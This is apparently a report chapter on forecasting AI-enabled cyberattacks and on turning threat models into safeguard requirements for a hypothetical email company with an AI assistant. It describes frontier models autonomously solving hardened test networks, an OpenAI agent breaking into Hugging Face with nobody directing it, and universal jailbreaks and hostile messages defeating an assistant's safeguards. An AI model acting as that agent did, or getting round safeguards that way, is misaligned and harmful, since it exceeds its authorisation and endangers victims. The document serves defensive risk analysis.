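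AISI then built harder ranges. It designed the hardest, Zero Energy, with advice from the NCSC, and did not build in an attack path for a model to find. The designers drew up a threat model for the network, and experts reviewed the network's security. On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both Astra models had solved the range without human help. The costs below come from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

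| Model | Runs solved | Median cost of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, from September | 11 of 11 completed runs | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, from November | 12 of 12 | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, so we can be 95% confident that its true success rate on this network is above 78%.

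This result is not a reliable estimate of the success rate against real companies. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it. It was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to navigate but also fewer ways in. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly what an attacker with an existing foothold would have. But AISI considers the result a minimum, and Thesis9 notes that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

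The change from no successes to only successes within a few months shows why it is hard to extrapolate success rates for complete attacks. A complete attack is a chain of steps, such as a series of exchanges that must all get past a safeguard. A model with a 90% chance of success at each step finishes 50 in a row only about once in 190 attempts, but at 99% it does so 61% of the time. A modest improvement on single steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in the success rate for complete attacks.

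Results from another evaluator fit this explanation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both short network-attack tasks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forecasters may therefore get earlier warning from scores on single steps than from complete attacks. Irregular also found almost no progress in evading detection, at 52% compared with 51%, and recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A company can expect faster attacks next year without assuming that evasion will improve as much.

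AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy range, and expected it to hold "for a lot longer" than it did (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). The models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so results from the two ranges can't be combined into one trend and extrapolated to 2028.

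### Asking experts

Experts can estimate probabilities that nobody has measured. In a Delphi study, they answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, then revise their answers, which reduces the influence of the most senior participants. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three such rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts rated 24 risks for the five years to late 2030.

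One of the 24 risks combined cyberattacks with the development and use of weapons. The experts gave it more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, even if governments and companies took pragmatic measures against it. They judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable sectors. They considered AI users among the most vulnerable groups, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing the risks.

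For the email company, the ranking is more useful than the percentages. The category covers both malicious software and biological weapons, so there is no separate figure for cyberattacks. The percentages are also hard to combine. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if no new measures are taken. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts need not have believed this, but a company that combined the figures could easily conclude it. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The experts also answered before any of the models in AISI's 2026 tests had been released.

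### Intelligence assessments, scenarios and warning signs

Intelligence agencies combine public information with secret sources, and British ones use fixed terms for probability. On their yardstick, "unlikely" means 25–35%, a "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%. Readers know how likely the agency thinks an event is and can later check how often its "likely" events happened, although they can't check the secret evidence. A precise probability also doesn't help if the predicted event is vaguely defined, since almost any outcome could count as making attacks "more effective".

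Many assessments depend on an assumption. NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI over the following two years, and would have given readers little guidance if one had occurred. Scenarios are meant to address this problem. Each describes one consistent future, without giving its probability, so that a team can check how its defences would perform there.

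In one scenario for the email company, an open-weight model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra appears in spring 2027. In another, no such model appears, but someone publishes a universal jailbreak for the model behind the assistant. The rule that customers must approve files sent to new addresses would help in both, so it is a safer choice than a measure that helps in only one. Scenarios can't show which future is more likely, and a team can easily overestimate the chance of a future it has described in detail.

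To set an early-warning indicator, a company decides in advance what sign to watch for and what it will do when the sign appears. OpenAI's indicator for cyber capabilities is its "Critical" threshold, which a model reaches if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level, and it launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. In its November safety report on GPT-6.2, OpenAI rated both models in that family Critical.

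The NCSC also wrote in its 2024 assessment that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI effectively. This sign comes late, because it appears only once the attacks are happening. The NCSC did not specify how large the rise must be, so two readers could disagree about whether the sign has appeared.

In 2026, evidence that AI could carry out cyber attacks appeared months before evidence that attacks had risen. Mythos Preview completed a test called The Last Ones in April, and in June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the US, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had since issued security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable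 rise in attacks. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks since September. A company that watched tests of AI models would have had about five months' warning, while one that waited for reports of attacks would have had none. However, a single case can't establish how long the delay usually is, and the next could be shorter.

### How the NCSC's forecasts turned out

The NCSC published a second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, on 7 May 2025. The table compares judgements from both assessments with what had happened by early December 2026.

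| Date | Judgement | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Reports describe individual cases, and no public count isolates the effect of AI | Unclear |
| January 2024 | More advanced uses of AI in attacks are unlikely before 2025 | The operation that Anthropic disrupted, in which agents broke into networks, came to light in November 2025 | Apparently right |
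| January 2024 | AI will give even highly capable states minimal help in moving through a network after a break-in | The agents in that operation mapped the victims' systems and analysed what they found | Probably too low |
| May 2025 | AI will almost certainly shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation | In Epoch AI's October 2026 experiment, an open-weight model turned Firefox fixes into attacks before users received them | Supported by a test |
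| May 2025 | AI tools will highly likely give more kinds of attacker the ability to break in | The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex | Supported |
| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing it, and two models solved Zero Energy | Overtaken |
| May 2025 | Technical surprise is likely | AISI's hardest range fell on its first use | Right, but hard to get wrong |

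The NCSC's most important miss was its judgement about automated attacks. The assessment said, without giving a probability, that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop". A company that relied on that sentence would have capped its estimate of advanced attacks at the number skilled people could direct. The agency's probability of 25–35% is easier to defend, because an event with that probability should happen about three times in ten, so one miss doesn't show that the agency judged badly. A defender could also argue that the Hugging Face break-in was an accident, that a test is not an attack, and that the agents the NCSC had seen criminals use were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

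The NCSC's predictions were most accurate when they forecast more of what was already happening. Its two apparent errors both concerned things AI could not yet do. This is a small sample, but it suggests reviewing assumptions of the form "attackers can't yet do this" more often than the rest. The email company might review these monthly and everything else quarterly.

The NCSC's newest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), covers the period to 2028. Its main public message was that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. According to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), the agency considered China probably the best equipped to carry one out. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports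 that the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, has also warned that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale. The agency's annual review says AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient.

If "likely" has its usual meaning here, the chance of large-scale exploitation of old technology by 2028 is 55–75%. That figure is for the whole country, so a company that runs old software can't treat it as its own chance of a break-in, although it can use it to decide what to replace first.

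The NCSC presented this assessment on 3 November. On 1 December, after the Zero Energy result, it published a new warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the agency now considers a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, although its advice to organisations is unchanged but more urgent. A company can still use forecasts to 2028 to decide which projects to start, but it needs to review them before then.

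### Preparing for developments nobody has named

A threat model can't list discoveries that nobody has made, but a company can still prepare for them by leaving a safety margin, making parts replaceable and keeping the power to restrict access.

A margin protects against faster growth than expected. If attacks double every d months, a safeguard built for m times the expected number lasts an extra d × log₂(m) months. The email company expects hostile messages per attacker to rise from 40 to 5,000 a day in a year, which means doubling every 1.7 months. A tenfold margin would last less than six months beyond the planned date. A margin is also a poor defence against sudden jumps. A published method that raises the success rate from one in a million to one in two would exceed a tenfold margin on the first day.

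Replaceable parts reduce Y, the time a replacement takes. The switch to post-quantum encryption is possible because NIST had standards based on different mathematics ready before the December findings. The email company could likewise keep a second filter built on a different model and make sure its software can run either. It should also be able to replace the model behind the assistant without rebuilding the assistant's connections to customers' calendars and banks. If these measures cut Y from 12 months to three, the company has nine fewer months to forecast.

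The power to restrict access matters most when no replacement is ready. OpenAI limits the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 to approved security users, and its models refuse a wider range of risky cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Restricting access also harms honest customers, which makes staff hesitate in an emergency. The email company should therefore decide beforehand who may switch off payments, which signs justify doing so, and how firms such as the accountants will pay their staff in the meantime. It could practise switching off payments twice a year and time it, because a restriction that takes two days instead of the planned hour gives attackers 47 more hours to steal money.

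## Estimating total risk from attackers, attempts and harm

The email company now has separate forecasts of how many people will attack it, how often they will try and how good their tools will be. To decide what a second filter or a slower payment system is worth, it has to combine these forecasts into one figure, such as the expected loss in a year. In 2025, researchers published two detailed models for such calculations. One estimates how much AI adds to the harm from cybercrime if criminals can use it freely, and the other how much harm an AI assistant's safeguards prevent.

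### Multiplying four factors

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

Their most detailed example is ransomware, software that criminals use to lock a company's files and demand payment. The attackers are groups of about ten people who rent the software from its makers and share the ransom with them. The victims are companies with 75 to 250 employees. The table gives the estimates for attackers who get no useful help from AI.

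| Factor | Most likely value | How the researchers reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | They assumed 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware, then kept only those of the right size that attack such companies in this way |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | They compared the working time an attack takes with records of past attacks |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | They multiplied the chances of completing each step, such as 60% for getting in and 50% for then running malicious code |
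| Harm per success | $0.8 million | They added an average ransom of $165,000 to a recovery cost of $650,000 |

The product is about $102 million in harm a year. Ransom makes up only a fifth of that, so an estimate based on what attackers earn would miss most of the harm.

Murray and colleagues checked the result against a known total. If everyone who rents ransomware earned as much per person as these groups, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million a year. Payments counted for 2024 totalled $813 million. This rough agreement supports the product of the factors more than each separate factor, because 400 attempts with a 3.2% chance of success would pass the same check.

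### From scenarios to estimates in six steps

In a companion paper, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. The possible combinations of attacker, target and method run into the hundreds. The team kept nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state, and used RAND's five levels to describe the attackers.
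2. Break each scenario into the four factors, and break the chance of success into steps from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.
3. Estimate a baseline for each factor, without help from AI.
4. Choose measurable signs of what an AI can do. The team used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
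6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

The fifth step lets the team update its estimates without asking the experts again. When a new AI model comes out, the team finds the hardest task the model can solve and looks up the matching estimates. But neither set of tasks tests social engineering (deceiving people), which is central to phishing, so the experts had to guess how well an AI that solves hacking puzzles would deceive people.

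The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts for this step, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study. For every factor and level of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. One scenario required 50 estimates from each expert per round, and the process can take up to a month of part-time work, so the nine experts covered only ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five invented experts.

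The sixth step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates yearly harm many times with randomly chosen inputs. In each run, the program picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run avoids mixing a pessimist's estimates with those of other experts. The results show how likely the yearly harm is to exceed any given amount.

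Multiplying the most likely values is simple but can give a misleading average. Murray and colleagues put the number of ransomware groups between 1 and 40 and the attempts per group between 75 and 500. Suppose, as a simplification, that 1, 10 and 40 groups are equally likely, and so are 75, 200 and 500 attempts. The averages are 17 groups and 258 attempts, or about 4,400 attacks a year. The most likely values, 10 and 200, give only 2,000. The average is higher because the ranges extend further above the most likely values than below them. For example, the number of groups can be 30 above the best guess but only 9 below it.

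### What the nine scenarios showed

With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates were higher still for an AI that could solve every task in both sets. Models have improved so much since then that the higher estimates are probably the better guide to late 2026.

To separate more attacks from better ones, Murray and colleagues calculate a ratio they call volume uplift:

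(attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker, without AI)

If AI raised the number of ransomware groups from 10 to 15 and each group's attempts from 200 to 300 a year, total attempts would rise from 2,000 to 4,500 a year, a volume uplift of 2.25. If it also raised the chance of success from 6.4% to 8%, and the harm per success stayed the same, expected harm would be about 2.8 times the baseline. The volume uplift doesn't show whether the extra attempts come from new groups or from existing groups making more attempts.

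Attack volume rose most in the scenarios for amateur phishing and for data theft with purchased passwords. It fell in the espionage scenario, where the simulated experts expected the AI of 2025 to hinder skilled spies more than help them. Expected harm also fell in the espionage scenario and in the scenario for ransomware against large companies.

The method may account for part of these falls. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. If an expert keeps the best guess of 10 groups but treats 5, 10 and 15 as equally likely, instead of 1, 10 and 40, the average number of attackers drops from 17 to 10, a 41% fall, even though the expert's best guess is unchanged. A company should therefore not conclude from this result that AI makes espionage rarer.

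No single factor explained the rise in harm across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts predicted that attackers who tried more often would attract police attention or run out of infrastructure. The automated attacks the NCSC reported in November 2026 suggest that these predictions may have underestimated the number of attempts per attacker.

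### Where the experts disagreed

The nine human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew when they considered a more capable AI. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. A 60% chance of getting into a network can rise by a factor of 1.7 at most, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit.

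Experts at the workshop also disagreed about whether AI would bring in many new criminal groups. Some argued that it would bring in few because the main barrier wasn't technical. For example, LockBit, a major supplier of ransomware, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to do without a supplier and use old ransomware code that anyone can find. Their critics replied that victims pay only groups with a reputation. The experts also disagreed about whether groups would attempt more attacks. Some thought AI would make this possible by taking over the slowest technical work, while others doubted that groups would want the attention that more attacks bring.

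The simulated experts' estimates were close to the human experts' for probabilities, differing by 6% on average, but as much as 70% lower for quantities. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were sometimes ten or more times higher. If the simulated experts' estimates were similarly low in the other eight scenarios, those scenarios understate the risk. But language models may not always err on the low side. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios agreed only moderately with people's and had a positive bias.

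### How much safeguards deter

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI, since even leading models can be jailbroken. Their estimates therefore can't be used to measure how much a safeguard reduces risk. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, treat a safeguard as a delay. An attacker who has to spend weeks getting round it may give up before causing harm.

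Their attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" here is a whole project on which the attacker spends more than two weeks, so it may include hundreds of what the email company would count as attempts. The model needs three kinds of information about these projects:

- The time-cost curve, p(t), gives the chance that an attacker succeeds after working for time t. There is one curve for attackers with no assistant (p_none), one for an assistant without safeguards (p_pre) and one for an assistant with them (p_post).
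- The distribution of time that attackers will invest, f_T(t), shows how long they would continue before stopping.
- The cost of evading safeguards, E(r), is the time an attacker needs to get r forbidden requests answered, beyond the time the project would take anyway.

The developer measures the third by having a red team work through a set of harmful requests while somebody records how many get answered and how long that takes. Bans would interrupt the testing, so the testers keep their accounts and the developer adds the time a banned person would need to open a new one. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measured the obstacle in money instead, comparing what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably.

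If an attacker makes Q requests a day, r requests take r ÷ Q days without safeguards. Safeguards add E(r) days, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success later:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The expected yearly harm in each situation is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the harm from each success. The integral is the average chance of success among attackers who stop at different times. To find the assistant's uplift, the developer calculates the harm with p_post and subtracts the harm with p_none. The paper's own equation for the harm with no assistant (equation 2) contains a mistake. It uses p_pre, the curve for the unguarded assistant, where the definitions call for p_none.

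Suppose that 100 people a year start a fraud project using an AI assistant, from which they need 40 answers at two a day. The project takes 20 days without safeguards and 35 days with them. Without any assistant, it would take 60 days. Forty of the people would finish the project if it took 20 days, 10 if it took 35 and two if it took 60. Everyone who finishes succeeds, nobody else does, and each success costs the victims $50,000.

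| Situation | Days needed | Successes a year | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60 | 2 | $100,000 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 40 | $2 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 35 | 10 | $500,000 |

Safeguards deter 30 of the 40 people who would otherwise succeed each year, leaving 10 successful frauds. Two of those would happen without the assistant, so the guarded assistant adds eight. Using the equation as printed, the developer would instead subtract 40 from 10 and conclude that the assistant prevents 30 frauds a year.

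If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that removes the 15 days, the number of successes returns to 40. The assistant's uplift rises from 8 to 38, although neither the model nor its users have changed.

The result depends heavily on how patient attackers are. If 30% of them, rather than 10%, would invest 35 days, the same safeguards would deter only 10 of the 40. A red team can measure the 15 days but not how long a criminal would persist, so Clymer and colleagues propose asking experts to estimate that.

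### A simulated collapse, and the argument built on it

A universal jailbreak raises the number of successful attacks only after a delay, because attackers still have to finish their projects. Clymer and colleagues simulated an assistant whose safeguards suddenly stop working. In the simulation, attackers partway through a project keep their progress and continue at the faster pace possible without safeguards. With the example values the researchers chose, the risk crossed the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared.

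The estimate assumes that the developer can correct a dangerous situation within one month of recognising it, by improving safeguards or restricting access. Three months would then be enough time to recognise and correct the problem, but only if the developer notices it within the first two.

Both periods are illustrative, and a shorter project leaves the developer less time to respond. In the fraud example, a person who starts on the day the jailbreak appears needs 20 days to finish. If the developer restores the safeguards after 30 days, only people who started in the first ten days can finish at the faster pace, which allows about one success. If restoring them takes 60 days, there are about four successes. If a project takes three days and the correction comes after a month, nearly everyone who started in that month would have had time to finish. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast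 attacks as an open problem.

They use the simulation in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. A safety case is also the last step in the UK AI Security Institute's five-step process for evaluating safeguards. Their main claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk of a certain kind of harm above a threshold. Three claims support it:

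1. The assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular route.
2. The risk from that route stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards work and the developer follows its procedures.
3. The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

The second claim requires the most evidence. The developer has to show that its red team is at least as capable as the expected attackers, that the test requests resemble real ones, and that the risk forecast for the next month is below the threshold. It also has to keep testing after release, with testers who can look for jailbreaks online and buy them, as attackers would.

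An outsider can challenge each of these claims separately, which is harder to do with a general assurance that a product is safe. But for several of them, including the claim that the uplift model is conservative, the only evidence in the example is "expert assessment". If those experts are wrong about how patient attackers are, careful red-teaming won't correct the mistake.

### If the number of attempts grows

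Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts a year, spread evenly over time. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. The AI Security Institute expects the number of people trying to evade safeguards to increase during deployment, according to its summary of the paper, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*.

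Suppose attempts at the fraud project grow 20-fold in a year, as the email company's attackers did when they increased from 10 to 200. The table shows the yearly rate at different times after launch.

| Months after launch | Attempts a year | Successes a year with safeguards | Successes a year after a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | 211 | 21 | 85 |
| 6 | 447 | 45 | 179 |
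| 12 | 2,000 | 200 | 800 |

By the sixth month, the guarded assistant contributes to more frauds than the unguarded one would have at launch. If the developer's threshold is 60 successes a year, the assistant crosses it after about seven months, even if the safeguards stay as strong as they were in testing. A jailbreak would not have pushed the rate over the threshold at launch, but it would three months later. A correction period that was safe on launch day may therefore be too long by the next review.

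Forecasting each month separately gives a total of about 63 successes for the first year, compared with 10 if attempts are fixed at 100. A cautious developer might instead use the highest expected number of attempts, 2,000, for the whole year. The resulting estimate of 200 successes would be about three times too high and might lead the developer to withdraw a useful product.

The new attackers may also be less determined than the first ones. If only 2% of the extra 1,900 would spend 35 days, safeguards would hold the year-end rate to 48 successes, below the threshold. A developer therefore has to forecast both how many attackers there will be and how determined they will be.

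### If attempts are not independent

Clymer and colleagues also assume that each attempt is independent of the others. Like a hidden flaw in the email company's filter, a universal jailbreak violates this assumption because it helps every attacker at once. A bad year can then be much worse, even if the average number of successes stays the same.

Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that someone publishes a universal jailbreak on the first day and nobody fixes it. The 100 fraud projects then produce 40 successes in a year with the jailbreak and 10 in a year without it, for an average of 16 a year. If each project had its own independent 16% chance of success, the average would be the same, but a year with 40 successes would practically never happen. A developer who assumed independence would therefore be unprepared for the years with a jailbreak, which are one in five on average.

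Average harm also rises faster than the number of attackers when attackers share discoveries. If 100 attackers together have a 20% chance of producing a public jailbreak in a year, 2,000 equally skilled ones have a 99% chance. Expected successes then rise from 16 to about 790, so 20 times as many attackers cause about 50 times as much harm. Neither this example nor the simulated collapse includes people who start a project because they have heard that the safeguards no longer work.

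The four-factor model has a similar gap. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose the number of groups is equally likely to be five or 15, each group makes 200 attempts a year, and the chance of success is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. If the number of groups and the chance of success are unrelated, the average is 120 successes a year. If the chance is always 10% with 15 groups and 2% with five, the average is 160, a third more.

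### Whether the numbers are worth having

Critics can object that such models turn guesses into figures that look like measurements. The ransomware estimate starts from an assumed 700 people and groups, and every later adjustment adds uncertainty. A reader who sees "$102 million a year" may not realise that the number of groups alone could be anywhere from 1 to 40. Experts can also share a bias. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that they may give too much weight to a recent, well-known failure. An expert who answered in the week after the Hugging Face break-in might well have given higher numbers than a month earlier.

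The researchers accept much of this. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and Clymer and colleagues call theirs "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They argue that people who decide without numbers still rely on assumptions, and that explicit numbers show where experts disagree. If two experts say that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware, they may appear to agree even though one expects a 20% rise and the other a tenfold one.

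The ransomware study supports this defence. Without numbers, Murray and colleagues might not have learned that their experts mostly agreed about the steps of an attack and disagreed about how many groups would join in. That disagreement depends partly on whether a newcomer needs a supplier and a reputation, which researchers could investigate by studying new ransomware groups. To test whether a specialist would notice false figures, they also secretly changed three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. Only one reviewer was tested, but the result suggests that at least some of the inputs are more than guesses.

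Murray and colleagues also argue that numerical estimates can be checked against what happens. If their model predicted a tenfold increase in damage and none appeared, they would know to revise it. Smaller predicted increases are harder to check because the underlying data vary so much. In one survey they used, the average ransomware recovery cost for companies with revenue under $10 million rose from $160,000 in 2023 to $1.2 million in 2024. With changes that large, nobody could tell whether AI had increased the harm by half.

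They also cite aviation, where US rules require any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The comparison supports setting numerical limits, but it doesn't show that the numbers available for AI are reliable. Engineers can test an aircraft part for thousands of hours, and the part doesn't adapt to safeguards the way attackers change their methods when defences improve. The ransomware model does not yet include any response from defenders.

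Estimates can avoid false precision by giving only the order of magnitude. Murray and colleagues describe a method that sorts likelihood and harm into broad bands. Ratios can also be more reliable than totals. If AI increases the number of ransomware groups by half, then assuming there would be 10 groups without AI when the true number is 20 halves the estimate of total harm but doesn't change the volume uplift.

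For many decisions, a company doesn't need a precise total. Suppose the developer in the fraud example can spend $300,000 a year on a measure that halves the number of successful frauds. At $50,000 per fraud, the measure pays for itself if there would otherwise be more than 12 successes a year. The forecast rises from 10 a year at launch to 200 a year later on, so the measure is worth buying almost anywhere in that range. If it cost $3 million a year, the break-even point would be 120 successes a year, and the developer would have good reason to find out how fast attempts are growing before paying for it.

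## Turning a threat model into requirements and revising it

The email company assumes that it faces up to 200 attackers with automated tools. Its engineers need requirements that state what the product has to do if this assumption is true, precisely enough for somebody to test. The company can derive a limit on access, a maximum success rate for attacks and a response time from the assumption.

### From 200 attackers to three requirements

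The company first has to decide how much harm it will accept, because no filter stops everything. Suppose it will accept ten stolen files a year. In its threat model for next year, the AI follows half of the hostile messages that get past the filter, and customers approve one hostile request in 20. A message that gets past the filter therefore has a one-in-40 chance of leading to a stolen file.

The limit on access comes first because the other two requirements depend on it. If 200 attackers each send 5,000 messages a week, they make 52 million attempts a year. If the assistant reads at most ten messages a day from any unfamiliar sender, the attackers can make only 730,000.

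Suppose the company sets aside one of its ten files for messages that slip past the filter by chance. The filter can then let through 40 of the 730,000 messages, or about one in 18,000. To be 95% confident that the filter meets that rate, testers need to send about 55,000 varied hostile messages without a failure. Without the limit on access, they would need to send nearly four million.

The other nine files are the allowance for methods that attackers discover and share. Under the earlier assumptions, 200 attackers take 15 days on average to find a new method, and the number who know it starts at one and doubles daily. If the method gets half of all messages past the filter, one message in 80 produces a stolen file. If the company fixes the problem at the end of the second day, the attackers have time to send 30 messages. With about 21 discoveries a year, they would get about eight files.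 If each fix took a day longer, they would get about 18, so to stay within the allowance the company needs a working fix within two days of a method's first use.

| Requirement | How to test it | What could make it inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads at most ten messages a day from an unfamiliar sender | Send 11 from one address, then spread them over several | Attackers use many addresses that the company can't connect |
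| The filter lets through at most one hostile message in 18,000 | Send 55,000 varied hostile messages | Customers approve more than one hostile request in 20 |
| A fix works within two days of a new method's first use | Plant a harmless new attack and time the response | News of a method spreads faster than expected |

Together, these requirements keep losses within ten files a year for up to about 224 attackers. With 400 attackers, the company could expect to lose about 16 files a year. If it could fix each new method within one day instead of two, it could stay within the ten-file limit for up to about 560 attackers.

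Limits on access also affect honest people. An online shop that writes to thousands of the company's customers would reach the ten-message limit within minutes, so the company would have to exempt verified senders. OpenAI accepted a similar drawback when it restricted its GPT-6 Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would prevent some legitimate security work.

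A fast response can also take more computing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring needs about 20% more computing and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model. The agent that broke into Hugging Face could have taken about 80 actions in that time.

### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

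In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out a process that developers can use to check whether their safeguards are good enough:

1. State the requirements. A rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards must prevent them from doing so. The institute recommends naming the threat actors and any assumptions.
2. Plan the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful help, some keep attackers off the system altogether, and some maintain the others over time.
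3. Collect evidence, for example from red teams, fixed sets of test requests and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of it or assess what the developer has collected.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were strong enough at release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them. The institute suggests giving this justification to outsiders for criticism.

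For the email company, the filter and the approval rule belong to the first group of safeguards, account bans to the second, and the two-day fix to the third. A company that thinks of safeguards as filters could easily leave out the third group.

The first step needs to be more precise than it is in the institute's example. A requirement to "prevent" misuse, taken literally, will fail, because the institute's own testers have jailbroken every system they examined. A developer needs a number, such as one message in 18,000. The requirement should also have to name the group of attackers, because the number makes sense only for a stated group. The process also leaves out theft of the model, which needs separate requirements.

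The justification can list separate claims, as a safety case does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes this approach to the risk that a misaligned AI model causes harm. One of its eight claims is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, so a critic can challenge that claim by naming a missing threat, without disputing any test result.

### How three companies' frameworks compare

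Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dated 15 April 2025, sets out the company's own approach, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how it meets legal requirements. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, but no new version appears to have followed.

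| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers covered | People with basic technical training, well-funded expert teams, and, for the most capable models, state-backed users and insiders | Novices, small organisations and experts | People with low to medium resources, and, for theft, insiders and well-resourced groups outside government |
| Left out | No threshold for cyberattacks | Its risk tiers exclude no attacker by name | Extra measures against misuse by insiders |
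| Growth in users or attack tools | Expects attackers to adapt, but sets no figure | Treats a capability test as a minimum, because tools improve | Considers the size of a release and past misuse, and tests models with added tools |
| What prompts a new assessment | A risk report every three to six months, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | Evidence from tests, monitoring and incidents | A significantly more capable version, or evidence from incidents and monitoring |

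All three also cover harm by the AI model itself.

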